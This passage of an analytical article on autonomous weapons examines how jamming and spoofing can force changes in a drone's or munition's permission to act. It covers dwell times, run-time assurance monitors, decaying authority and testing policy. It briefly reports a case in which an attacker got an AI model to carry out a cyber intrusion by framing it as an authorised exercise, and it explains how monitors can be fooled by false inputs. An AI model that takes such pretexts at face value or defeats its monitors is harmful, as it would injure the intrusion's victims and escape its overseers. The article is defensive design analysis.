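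This asymmetry makes sense when one mistake is much worse than the other. A munition that loses its permission by mistake may miss a target, while one that regains it by mistake may kill the wrong people. For a weapon that defends a ship against missiles, the two mistakes are much closer in severity. Oktenli accepts this, and wants the military to prescribe a process and let the numbers vary by type of weapon.

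The first step is to list what must be true before the system may take each action. A munition might need only a rough position to navigate, a working camera to search, and an identified target inside the permitted area to attack. If satellite positioning fails but the camera still works, the munition loses only the permissions that depend on satellite positioning. Lawyers and military reviewers would see the list before anyone used the weapon.

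Oktenli also wants to tie each permission to the evidence it was based on. Suppose a munition has permission to attack a truck it is tracking. If the tracker jumps to a bus, or the calculated position suddenly changes, the permission lapses and the munition needs a new one. This would help with the earlier problem, where the tracker switches targets after the link has failed but the permission state still shows one approved target.

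The hard part is deciding how much the evidence may change before a permission expires. A camera delivers many frames a second and trucks move, so a permission tied to one exact frame would expire almost immediately. The designer must therefore allow some change, and an attacker can try to stay within that limit, for example by shifting a false position very slowly.

### Hysteresis and dwell time

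Slow recovery usually combines *hysteresis*, the stricter threshold for returning to a state, with a waiting period. Suppose the software scores the quality of its evidence, *q*, from 0 to 1, and uses a lower threshold *L* and a higher threshold *H*:

- If *q* < *L*, it removes the permission.
- If *q* > *H*, it restores the permission.
- If *q* lies between them, it changes nothing.

Oktenli's design for a small test vehicle, the *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, sets *L* at 0.6 and *H* at 0.8.

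The gap between the thresholds keeps ordinary noise from repeatedly switching a permission on and off. Suppose the true quality stays at 0.7, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a single threshold at 0.7, the permission changes on average every second reading. With thresholds at 0.6 and 0.8, a reading has to be two standard deviations off to change the permission, which happens about once in 44 readings.

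A jammer can cause much larger swings in quality, from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and back, crossing both thresholds each time. Hysteresis alone therefore gives little protection against an attacker who switches a jammer on and off.

The waiting period, or *dwell time*, helps more. With a dwell time of *D* seconds, a lost permission returns only after *q* has stayed above *H* for *D* seconds without a break.

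### Two seconds of noise, five of quiet

Suppose a jammer transmits for *b* seconds, pauses for *g* seconds, and repeats. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the weapon loses its full permission as soon as the noise starts and has perfect evidence again as soon as it stops. The share of time during which the weapon has full permission is then

*F* = max(0, *g* − *D*) / (*b* + *g*)

With two seconds of noise, five seconds of quiet and no dwell time, *F* is 5/7, or 71%, so the weapon is allowed to attack most of the time. It loses and regains this permission once every seven seconds, which makes about 17 changes a minute, and the enemy decides when each permitted period begins.

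With a dwell time of 20 seconds, five seconds of quiet are too short to restore the permission, so it stays off and the switching ends. But an attacker who only wants to keep it off can now transmit much less, because each two-second burst restarts the 20-second count. For a burst length *b* and dwell time *D*, the attacker has to transmit for *b* / (*b* + *D*) of the time, which is 2/22, or about 9%.

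| Dwell time | Time with full permission (2 s noise, 5 s quiet) | Changes per minute | Transmission needed to deny full permission (2 s bursts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 17 | 100% |
| 3 seconds | 29% | 17 | 40% |
| 6 seconds | 0% | 0 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 0% | 0 | 9% |
| 60 seconds | 0% | 0 | 3% |

A three-second dwell time doesn't reduce the switching at all, because the pause between bursts is longer. The dwell time has to be longer than the pause to end the switching, but the attacker chooses how long to pause. An attacker who knows about the 20-second rule could wait slightly longer than 20 seconds between bursts and make the weapon switch again. The weapon would then change state only about five times a minute, though, and would have full permission for just a moment in each cycle.

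Shorter bursts let the attacker deny the permission with even less transmission time. If half a second of noise is enough to remove the permission, the attacker needs to transmit only about 2% of the time against a 20-second dwell time. The designer could make the software ignore very short lapses, but the weapon would then keep its permission to attack during those lapses, even though the evidence for it had already failed.

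Real equipment wouldn't follow this pattern so neatly. The Bebop 2 took about a minute to accept a new satellite signal after losing the old one, so a similar receiver could stay without a position through many five-second pauses. This delay would act as an unplanned dwell time. A radio link may recover much faster, so the 71% figure is more realistic for a permission that depends only on the link.

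### Does caution give the enemy a sanctuary?

Oktenli himself raises the objection that an adversary who knows interference narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon can't attack.

The objection is stronger than this because, as in the example above, the adversary doesn't have to jam continuously. With a 20-second dwell time, two-second bursts totaling about five and a half minutes of transmission would deny full permission for an hour. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming. He uses this to argue against restoring permission too quickly, but it is also an argument against very long dwell times.

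He replies that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming. The adversary is already attacking the weapon's sensors, navigation and links, and full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This argument holds for a munition like the one in the earlier example, which picks many more wrong targets when no operator checks its choices. But a rocket launcher protected by a jammer is still safe from that munition for as long as the bursts continue.

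More usefully, he also proposes that designers define a "degraded-mode floor" before the mission, a set of useful actions that the weapon can still take when its evidence is poor. A munition that may no longer attack could still navigate, search, track a target, move to a better position, relay data or return. If it tracked the rocket launcher and then flew out of the jammed area, it could report the launcher's position to an artillery unit. The weapon could also still be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, so the enemy would have to deceive those sensors as well as jam the radio.

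Whether a floor like this is enough depends on how much harm a delay would do. A munition that can circle for an hour loses little by waiting 20 seconds, unless the jammer outlasts its battery. If the system is defending a ship, a two-second burst of jamming would remove its permission to fire for 22 seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 6.6 kilometres. The floor would still allow the system to navigate and relay data, but those functions would do little to protect the ship from an incoming missile.

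Such a weapon needs to recover faster, and the best way to do that safely is to use independent evidence. If a second sensor that the jammer doesn't affect can confirm the first sensor's readings, the designer may be able to cut the dwell time from 20 seconds to three. An attacker using two-second bursts to prevent recovery would then have to transmit 40% of the time instead of 9%, which takes more effort and gives the defenders more chance to find the transmitter.

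The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long dwell time for every weapon, but a much weaker one against slow recovery itself. Instant recovery lets an enemy influence when a weapon is allowed to attack, whereas slow recovery mostly lets the enemy influence when it is barred from attacking. The second weakness is clearly better for a munition that flies near civilians.

Another limit of a dwell time is that it measures only how long the evidence has looked good, and false evidence can look good for as long as the attacker keeps supplying it. For example, a steady false position would pass a 20-second test and probably a 20-minute one.

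### A check outside the model

In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a mechanism outside the AI model should decide whether an action is authorised and block it if it isn't. His example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked attacker got a model to carry out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. If the model that plans an action also decides whether it is authorised, an attacker can use the same false story to influence both decisions.

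The mechanism would pause the system before any high-stakes action and abort the action if authorisation did not arrive within a time limit. The level of authorisation required would depend on the harm the action could do. A munition could change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

Oktenli gives four possible outcomes: act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort. A jammed link rules out the handover, so a weapon that needed a human decision could only hold or abort. As before, cutting the link can stop the weapon but can't make it attack.

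A check outside the model stops an attacker from persuading the model to change its level of autonomy. It protects much less against a false position if the check and the model get their position from the same receiver.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can hand control to a trusted backup, is the kind of outside check engineers know best. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the method. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, has credited Auto GCAS with saving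 13 lives and 12 aircraft, though that count is now some years old.

A *primary controller* normally controls the machine. It can be a pilot, a neural network or any other complex system, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The *monitor* checks each command before the machine carries it out. If the command would take the machine out of the *safe set*, the *switching condition* is met and the *backup* takes over.

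The safe set is smaller than the set of situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a drone must not cross a geofence. It is flying straight towards it at speed *v*, its distance from the boundary is *d*, and its strongest braking is *a*. The drone is in the safe set only if it can still stop in time:

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

A drone flying towards a boundary at 20 metres a second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres away, it hasn't crossed the boundary yet, but no command can prevent it from crossing. The monitor therefore has to compare the drone's distance from the boundary with 40 metres, plus a margin for delay and wind.

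Braking from inside the safe set always keeps the drone inside it. If the monitor switches to the backup in time, the drone can't cross the boundary, no matter how bad the primary controller's commands are. The method suits AI systems well because engineers can verify a short braking rule much more easily than a neural network, and they don't have to repeat the work when someone retrains the network.

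The backup also has to end somewhere safe. Landing is a sensible backup over a field, but over water it can mean losing the drone. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, gives the example of a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water.

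Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two rules for returning control to the primary controller. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, much as the Bebop 2 did. A *latched* system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a human decision. The 3DR Solo behaved like a latched system because it waited for its pilot. Oktenli's slow recovery is also a latched rule, and its release condition is lasting evidence.

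Unlatched systems can *chatter*, switching rapidly between the two controllers. Hysteresis reduces this, and so does blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary. A newer type of run-time assurance calculates the safe command closest to the primary controller's command instead of switching controllers, so it may slow the drone slightly rather than brake hard. An attacker would find it harder to make such a system jump between modes, but a false position would still make it calculate the wrong command.

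### A correct monitor with a wrong position

The proof that the drone can't cross the geofence applies to its real position and speed, but the monitor has only measurements of them. If those measurements are false, the drone can still cross even if the monitor does every calculation correctly.

Suppose a false signal makes the drone's calculated position 50 metres farther from the geofence than its real one. When the drone is really 30 metres away, the monitor calculates 80 metres and lets it continue. By the time the calculated distance falls to 40 metres, the drone is already 10 metres past the geofence. The backup brakes as designed, but the drone stops 50 metres past the geofence.

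The same error in the other direction would stop the drone 50 metres too early. An attacker could use this to keep the drone out of a place it was allowed to enter, again without any fault in the monitor or the backup.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend several checks on the data a monitor receives. Software can look for missing heartbeats and for values outside a reasonable range. A separate *failure monitor* can detect a failed or outdated sensor signal and prevent the system from acting on it. These checks matter even without an attacker, because a navigation failure could otherwise make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But they work best on data that are missing, old or implausible, so they may miss a false position that is only 50 metres from the real one.

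The designer also has to decide what happens after a check finds a problem. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That is sensible in an aircraft with a conscious pilot, who can keep flying. If the primary controller is an unverified AI system, the same rule removes the protection and leaves the AI system in control. An attacker could then switch off the monitor by causing a fault that it detects. An uncrewed machine needs a backup that works without the failed input, such as a slow descent that doesn't use position data.

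Run-time assurance can also lose its users' trust. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They had good reason, because one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Based on test flights that showed when pilots felt they had to pull up, the developers treated a recovery as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

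A system that waits this long has little time to compare its data with other sources. One that acts earlier gives more false alarms, and an attacker who can provoke a few of them might get the operators to disable it. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to engage after the shootdowns, which suggests that this could happen with weapons too.

Systems with several safety limits have another weakness, because they may have to break one limit to respect another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the more urgent danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, it may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. This is the right priority if both dangers are real, but an attacker who could fake the danger of hitting the ground might use it to push the aircraft across the geofence.

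The white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute proposes "secure" run-time assurance against such threats. It would add machine learning to detect unusual behaviour and a *zero-trust* architecture, in which components have to prove their identity to each other even within the same system. Identity checks would help against an intruder who sends false messages. The machine learning is more doubtful, because engineers trust the monitor mainly for its simplicity, and a learned detector would itself need a lot of verification.

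### Removing permission in steps

Run-time assurance usually switches between two controllers. Other designs remove permissions in several steps, so that a single disturbance takes away only part of the machine's autonomy. The attacker gains less from each forced change, but the designer has more rules to get right. A system with two states has two possible transitions, one with four has 12, and one with five has 20.

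Mistakes in these transitions are easy to miss. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) introduces a tool that exposes drones to expected and unexpected events to find missing transitions and faults that appear only with unusual timing.

Oktenli's rover has four levels of autonomy. At the highest, it navigates and plans by itself. At the next level down, it has to drive more slowly and take conservative paths. At the third, it may only wait or return to base unless an operator supervises it. At the lowest, its motors are off, which is a good fallback for a small ground vehicle but not for an aircraft.

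The rover calculates a trust score from its sensors and lowers or raises its autonomy at the two thresholds given earlier. It also has dwell times and an "oscillation guard", which prevents more than two transitions in any ten seconds. Taken literally, the guard could slow the removal of autonomy. If the rover moved down one level at a time, it would need three transitions to reach the lowest level after a sudden collapse in trust, and the guard would delay the third. Applying the guard only to upward transitions would solve this.

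The trust score also falls immediately if one sensor disagrees with all the others, however reliable that sensor has been. This makes it hard for an attacker to get the rover to accept one false reading, but spoofing a single sensor could be enough to force the rover to a lower level of autonomy.

### Gears

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a control system for robots and software agents. It has five "gears", including ones for observing, suggesting, planning and executing, and the current gear determines what kind of action an agent may take. When several machines work together, a separate layer above the gears determines how the group is governed.

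The separation is useful because a problem with one action need not change the autonomy of the whole group. For example, a robot arm with a faulty position reading could drop from executing actions to suggesting them while the rest of the group carried on as before.

Ramaswamy and Wang simulated a cell of three robot arms over 10,000 episodes, with faults based on real measurements of how such arms lose accuracy. Their system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and was 3.5 times faster at detecting them. They also give proofs, including one that the machines will not collide if the stated assumptions hold.

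The difference between 99.6% and 2.1% is so large that it may be due more to a weak baseline than to the gears. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised an alarm in every episode would score 100%. More importantly for forced transitions, an attacker, unlike wear in a robot arm, would deliberately choose errors small enough to stay below the alarm threshold or large enough to force a lower gear.

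### Authority that decays

Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, ties permission to time instead of to sensor quality. His design is for drones and sensors that lose contact with headquarters for hours, days or weeks. The longer a machine has gone without a successful verification, the less it may do. If *t* is the time since the last one, its authority *A*(*t*) falls in steps:

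| Time since last verification | Authority | What the machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 hours | Full | Everything authorised before the mission |
| 24 to 48 hours | Reduced | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend an attack |
| 48 to 72 hours | Minimal | Sense passively and report its status |
| Over 72 hours | Essential | Protect itself and send a beacon signal |

Commanders, lawyers and safety officials would sign the permissions before the mission, and the machine would enforce them without outside help. The machine's authority would fall only as time passed since the last verification, so a two-second burst of noise couldn't lower it. An attacker would have to keep the machine disconnected for a whole day to take away the first permission by jamming.

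But the slow decay gives little protection during that day. A drone whose position estimate has been false for ten minutes still has full authority under this schedule, so it also needs faster rules that respond to bad evidence.

The example thresholds also fit Campbell's own scenarios badly. His surveillance drones fly missions of only 8 to 12 hours, so their authority would never decay. His ground sensors stay out for 30 days and may be disconnected for days or weeks, so they would stop doing their job after three days without contact. Campbell lets planners choose different thresholds for each mission, and they would clearly have to. Shorter thresholds let a jammer disable the machine sooner, but lengthening them gives an attacker more time to exploit a machine that nobody can contact.

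An attacker who wants to restore a machine's expired authority would target its clock, because turning the clock back makes the last verification look more recent than it is. Campbell's defences include a tamper-resistant chip with counters that only go up, comparison with the clocks of nearby machines, and GPS time where available. GPS time is the weakest of these where signals are being spoofed, because a false satellite signal can carry a false time as well as a false position.

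If the clock shows a date before the mission began, the machine has to drop to zero authority. This stops an attacker from regaining permissions by resetting the clock, but it also lets anyone who can corrupt the clock disable the machine. Campbell advises against relying on decay for security-critical decisions on machines without a protected chip. He would give those machines minimal authority from the start and require human approval for consequential actions.

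### What the simulations measured

Oktenli's *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (2026) applies the rover's approach to a drone. Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) describes the software that decides how a locked-out machine regains its authority, in four phases, and *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* describes how a machine could calculate its trust in its sensors from signed records.

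| Design | Test | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026) | 350 simulated runs with seven kinds of fault | Design validated in simulation | Self-published; physical rover unfinished in March 2026 |
| Oktenli's drone | 250 simulated runs with five kinds of attack or failure | Loss of trust detected in under 200 milliseconds | Self-published; times come from a simulated clock |
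| *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* | Over 27,000 simulated trials | Recovery software checked against a list of hazards | Self-published; not tested with real hardware |
| *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* | 10,000 simulated runs | Strong protection against replayed records, if the security chip is intact | Self-published; physical attacks left open |
| Ramaswamy and Wang's gears | 10,000 simulated episodes | 99.6% of anomalies detected | Preprint, not yet reviewed |
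| Campbell's decaying authority | None; engineering estimates | About 15 milliseconds of extra processing, give or take 40% | Preprint, not reviewed; no prototype |

Thousands of simulated trials can show that the software follows its rules in the situations its author thought of, but not that the author thought of the right ones. The drone's 200 milliseconds likewise measures how quickly the software reacts to a modelled attack, and a real spoofer could try to avoid causing any sudden loss of trust.

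The recovery software calculates a score from five kinds of evidence: the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the machine's records, the operator's confirmation, whether the anomalies have cleared, and how long the machine has been locked out. The last is somewhat questionable evidence, because a lockout gets longer whether or not the attacker has left. Oktenli's list of what the software lacks includes a hardware check that its inputs are genuine.

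Run-time assurance is much better supported than any of these designs, since Auto GCAS has saved pilots and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues is peer-reviewed. But Auto GCAS saved those pilots from accidents, which is weak evidence of how well run-time assurance would work when an enemy falsifies its inputs.

Oktenli plans seven experiments with the physical rover, with at least 30 trials of each. They include tests of false readings from its laser scanner and of a full sequence in which the rover is deceived, loses its authority and recovers. These trials would improve on simulation, but a rule that never failed in 30 trials could still have a failure rate of almost 10%.

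## How can the signals behind the switch be protected and tested?

Making a weapon wait before it regains a permission doesn't protect against a false signal that stays steady. To defend against such a signal, designers have to protect the signals or compare several of them. Most available protections deal with forged signals and don't prevent jamming.

### Signed commands

To authenticate a command, the ground station calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the message if the codes differ. A timestamp lets the drone reject a genuine command that an adversary has recorded and sent again later. The MAVLink format offers this kind of authentication as an option. Its codes are 48 bits long, so a random guess would succeed about once in 280 trillion attempts.

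Signatures stop an outsider from ordering a drone to hover or land, or from sending it false heartbeats.

Message authentication doesn't stop jamming. A drone can't check a message that never arrives, and it has to discard a genuine message that interference has damaged. An adversary who can't forge messages can therefore still force the lost-link response. This is usually better for the defender than a forged command, because the drone then does something its designer chose.

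Signatures also fail if the adversary has the key or controls a machine that uses it. Yu and colleagues describe Maldrone, malicious software that let a remote hijacker take control of a consumer drone through a backdoor. Checking messages on the radio link can't help once an attacker controls the drone's own software. If a fleet shares one key, capturing a single drone could expose the rest. Separate keys limit the damage but are harder to manage, and a drone with the wrong key will reject its real operator's commands. Sometimes it is better to remove a dangerous command altogether, as the successor to TCAS II in effect does.

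### Signed satellite signals

Satellite navigation can use signatures too. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and Europe's Galileo system signs the navigation data it broadcasts to civilian users. A receiver that checks the signature can reject forged data.

But a signature on the data doesn't prove that the signals arrived on time, so a rebroadcast of genuine signals can still produce a wrong position. If the receiver takes all its signals from that rebroadcast, it calculates the position of the antenna that captured them. Even tiny changes in timing matter because the signals travel at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a millionth of a second.

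Galileo's method also involves a short delay, because the satellites release the key for checking the data after the data itself. A drone can either wait for the key or use the position unchecked. Waiting makes little difference on a long flight over open country but could be a problem between buildings.

### Antennas, cameras and inertial sensors

A directional antenna can reduce jamming by receiving less from the jammer's direction. Some military receivers do this by combining the signals from several small antennas. In theory, an array of *N* antennas can block signals from up to *N* − 1 directions, so four antennas can block three jammers. A fourth jammer, or a jamming signal reflected off a building, can still get through.

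The same array can help expose spoofing because genuine satellite signals arrive from across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction. An adversary with several transmitters can weaken this check. Behzadan warned that blocking a direction can also cut friendly links.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but their small errors add up. If a sensor's acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

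½ × *b* × *t*²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more. Inertial navigation can therefore guide a drone through a short loss of satellite signal, or show that a satellite position has jumped. It is much less useful against a false position that moves slowly, because the difference may be mistaken for inertial drift. If the drone has been using false satellite positions to correct its inertial estimate, that estimate is wrong as well.

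Cameras can correct the drift by matching the ground to stored images. Radio jammers can't block them, but they can fail in darkness, fog or smoke, or over featureless water. They work best over distinctive terrain that hasn't changed since the images were taken, a condition that is hard to meet near a front line.

### A robot with two radios

A backup link can stop jamming from triggering a change in autonomy if the machine switches to it quickly enough. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small wheeled robot that received its commands over Wi-Fi. The robot drove around a one-metre square while a transmitter jammed its connection for five seconds.

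A radio receiver on the robot monitored the signal for interference. The researchers had trained a classifier on recordings of normal Wi-Fi traffic and of jamming, and three positive results in a row counted as an attack. They also compared two ways of switching to a second Wi-Fi band. A robot with one radio had to leave the first network, find the second, prove its identity and reconnect. A robot with two radios was already connected to both networks, so its software only had to redirect the traffic.

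| Detector and link | Average recovery time | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, one radio | 6.001 seconds | Not reported |
| Classifier, one radio | 2.549 seconds | 2.84 cm |
| Classifier, two radios | 0.141 seconds | 0.60 cm |

The second radio reduced the path error by 78.9% compared with software reconnection. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same detector. The fixed-threshold version took longer to recover than the jamming lasted, so a robot that waited for the jamming to end might have done better.

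The 141 milliseconds are counted from when the robot declares an attack, so they exclude the time it takes to detect the jamming. Barajas and colleagues report a detection delay of about 0.6 seconds for the fixed-threshold detector but do not give one for the classifier. If it was similar, the full interruption lasted about three-quarters of a second. The robot moved at less than seven centimetres a second, so it covered about five centimetres in that time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 15 metres.

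Even so, that is much shorter than the roughly five seconds of missing heartbeats that typically count as a lost link. A drone that recovered this quickly would keep its operator and stay at the same level of autonomy.

The test used one robot, 15 runs and one simple form of jamming, a steady tone that stayed in one band. The researchers acknowledge that a jammer that followed the robot to the second band, or covered both, could defeat the method. Both networks also came from the same router, so a fault in it would have cut both links.

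The paper also contains two mistakes. It claims that the worst lap with two radios was better than the best lap with one, but the error was 0.88 centimetres on the former and 0.70 on the latter. Its formula for the detection delay gives about 30 microseconds with the stated numbers, instead of 0.6 seconds. Neither mistake undermines the main result that staying connected to two networks is faster than joining a new one, but the exact figures deserve less confidence until someone repeats the test.

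A backup link can also hide a problem if it carries heartbeats but is too slow for video, because the lost-link response won't start even though the operator can't see. The software should therefore check whether the link can carry what the operator needs for each permission. For example, a link that is good enough for ordering a drone home may be too slow for approving a target.

### What should an alarm do?

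Detecting an attack helps only if the machine has a useful response, because detection alone doesn't block the attack. That response also determines how much harm a false alarm does. The robot with two radios loses a fraction of a second if it switches links by mistake, while a drone that ends its mission by mistake loses the rest of the mission.

Detectors also have trouble distinguishing an attack from ordinary noise. Barajas and colleagues found that normal background signals often exceeded their fixed threshold, so they trained a classifier. But they trained it on known examples of interference, so its results are little evidence of how well it would detect jamming that looks different. They also give no overall false-alarm rate, which a designer would need before letting such a detector remove a weapon's permission to attack.

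### Two out of three

Comparing independent sources can reveal a false signal that looks fine by itself. Suppose a munition can confirm its position by satellite navigation, camera or radio beacon, and an adversary who attacks all three has an independent 20% chance of fooling each one. The munition could require confirmation from any one source, any two, or all three before it restores a permission.

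If one source is enough, the chance that the adversary fools the rule is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If the rule needs two, it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10%. If it needs all three, it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. (This assumes that the fooled sources all support the same false position, which is the worst case.)

The strictest rule, which looks best without jamming, is also the easiest to disrupt by jamming. Suppose jamming blocks each source half the time, again independently. At least one source is then available 87.5% of the time, at least two are available 50% of the time, and all three only 12.5%. A munition that needs all three would therefore be unable to regain its permission most of the time, even if nobody had sent a false signal.

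Under the three-source rule, an adversary has to fool all three sources to restore the permission but can block it by jamming one. Under the one-source rule, the adversary can restore the permission by fooling one source but has to jam all three to block it. In general, if *k* of *n* sources must agree, the adversary has to fool *k* sources to restore the permission or jam *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. Raising *k* therefore makes it harder to restore the permission by fooling sources and easier to block it by jamming them.

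Adding sources can lower the chance of being fooled without making the rule harder to meet. If three of five sources must agree, the chance of being fooled falls to about 6%, and the rule can still be met half the time, the same as with two out of three. However, the extra sensors add weight and cost.

Different permissions can require different numbers of sources. Returning home with a slightly wrong position is often safer than staying put, so one or two sources may be enough. An attack near civilians justifies requiring all three, if the munition can wait.

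### When one jammer reaches them all

These numbers depend on the sources failing independently. If a single jammer blocks all three, or one trick fools all three, the number that must agree no longer matters.

| Sources that must agree | Fooled independently | Available under independent jamming | Fooled together | Available if one jammer blocks all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 49% | 87.5% | 20% | 50% |
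| Two of three | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| All three | 0.8% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |

The strictest rule is now fooled 25 times as often as it would be if the sources were independent. Even a partial connection between them makes the rule much easier to fool. If one attack in ten fools all three sources together, and the other nine affect each source independently, the adversary beats the strictest rule about 11% of the time.

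Signal sources can be less independent than they look. For example, one jammer may block GPS, GLONASS and Galileo because their separate satellites use nearby radio frequencies.

A camera and a satellite receiver are a better pair because the same transmitter can't easily affect both. They can still fail together on a battlefield with both smoke and jamming, or if an intruder alters the software that combines their readings. So designers should count the attacks needed to defeat a switching rule, not just the sensors on the drone.

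### What the Pentagon's manual requires

Testers can check whether sources fail together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing how well AI-enabled and autonomous systems perform under realistic conditions and survive attacks. It covers systems throughout their service life, so testing continues after troops receive them.

The manual requires live-fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality, to cover ways of attacking AI, such as corrupting its data or deceiving it. Testers must also consider attacks on the system's sensors. They must use both real equipment and simulation to explore failures and degraded conditions, and must assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

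These requirements cover much of what a forced transition involves, but the manual doesn't call for testing the transition itself. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute says the manual directs testing to include "cognitive electronic attack". This slightly overstates the requirement, because the manual mentions the term only as an example. A program could follow the manual and still never test whether intermittent jamming makes a weapon regain its permission to attack.

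Under the manual, testers should also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode when it performs badly. This is sensible, but it makes bad performance another trigger for a switch. An adversary who can cause bad performance may be able to force the return, and an earlier version could contain a flaw that the developers have since fixed.

The manual is also limited mainly to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as when a target tracker is trained on labelled images. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It may therefore not cover a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

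The Pentagon also has guidance for earlier stages of development. Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) reports that a newer manual sets procedures for cyber testing across all the department's systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, recommends "failure path testing", in which testers deliberately cause problems such as invalid inputs or a failed network and check how the system recovers. The guidebook warns that complex systems have too many possible failures for testers to map easily.

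### Few places to jam

Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against realistic countermeasures, but few American ranges can run them. Defense One (2025) reports that, according to a Joint Staff manual, the United States regularly holds GPS and cellular jamming exercises at effectively only two sites, one in New Mexico and one in Nevada. Elsewhere, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve the jamming and warn pilots about the interruption.

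Restrictions on jamming make sense because a jammer aimed at a test drone can also affect airliners and nearby towns. The FCC (2026), which regulates American radio use, has granted only a limited number of experimental licences for testing counter-drone systems. Some counter-drone training for soldiers leaves out jamming, partly because of the domestic restrictions, according to CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*.

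Even on a suitable range, the jamming may not be realistic. In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, tested drones and radios from five companies in Alaska. Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Defense News' *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reports that much of the jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It affected the drones' control links less than the organisers had hoped, and the testers shifted their attention to satellite navigation. A drone that keeps its link against old equipment might still lose it to a modern jammer.

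Delays make this worse. Some companies wait 12 to 18 months for an Army range, according to Straight Arrow's *Army wants drone testing to look more like Ukraine's battlefield*. Jammers in Ukraine can change several times in that period, so a company may test against outdated ones.

Access to test ranges has started to improve. In August 2026, the U.S. Army announced that companies could use four ranges in the United States and one abroad (*Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). Companies don't need an existing government partnership, and a site in Michigan offers electronic warfare conditions modelled on Ukraine, according to Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026). It is too early to tell how much this will shorten the wait.

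Testers also need to repeat the same attack after developers change a switching rule. Otherwise, a better result might only mean the second attack was weaker. The U.S. Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona says it can recreate the exact radio environment of an earlier test. This is particularly useful for testing timing rules, because a small difference in the length of a pause can change the outcome.

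### Recording what the weapon may do

Oktenli proposes that testers plot a weapon's permission state throughout an attack. They would check whether it loses permission when it should, regains it too early, or switches back and forth under intermittent jamming. They would also check whether a permission based on old evidence remains in force after the software version changes.

Suppose the rule is that a munition regains permission to attack only after 20 seconds of good evidence. Testers jam it for two seconds, pause for five, and repeat this for ten minutes. They then check the record to confirm that the munition lost permission at the start and did not regain it until at least 20 seconds after the last burst. If permission returned during a pause, the rule failed, even if the munition never attacked anything.

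This is the best argument for the proposal, because a test that records only attacks can easily miss the failure. Suppose a false signal gives the munition permission to attack for one minute in every test, and civilian lorries pass at random, once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that one passes during that minute is about 5%. Even if the munition attacked every lorry it detected, testers would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a wrongful attack. A record of the permission state would show the problem in the first run.

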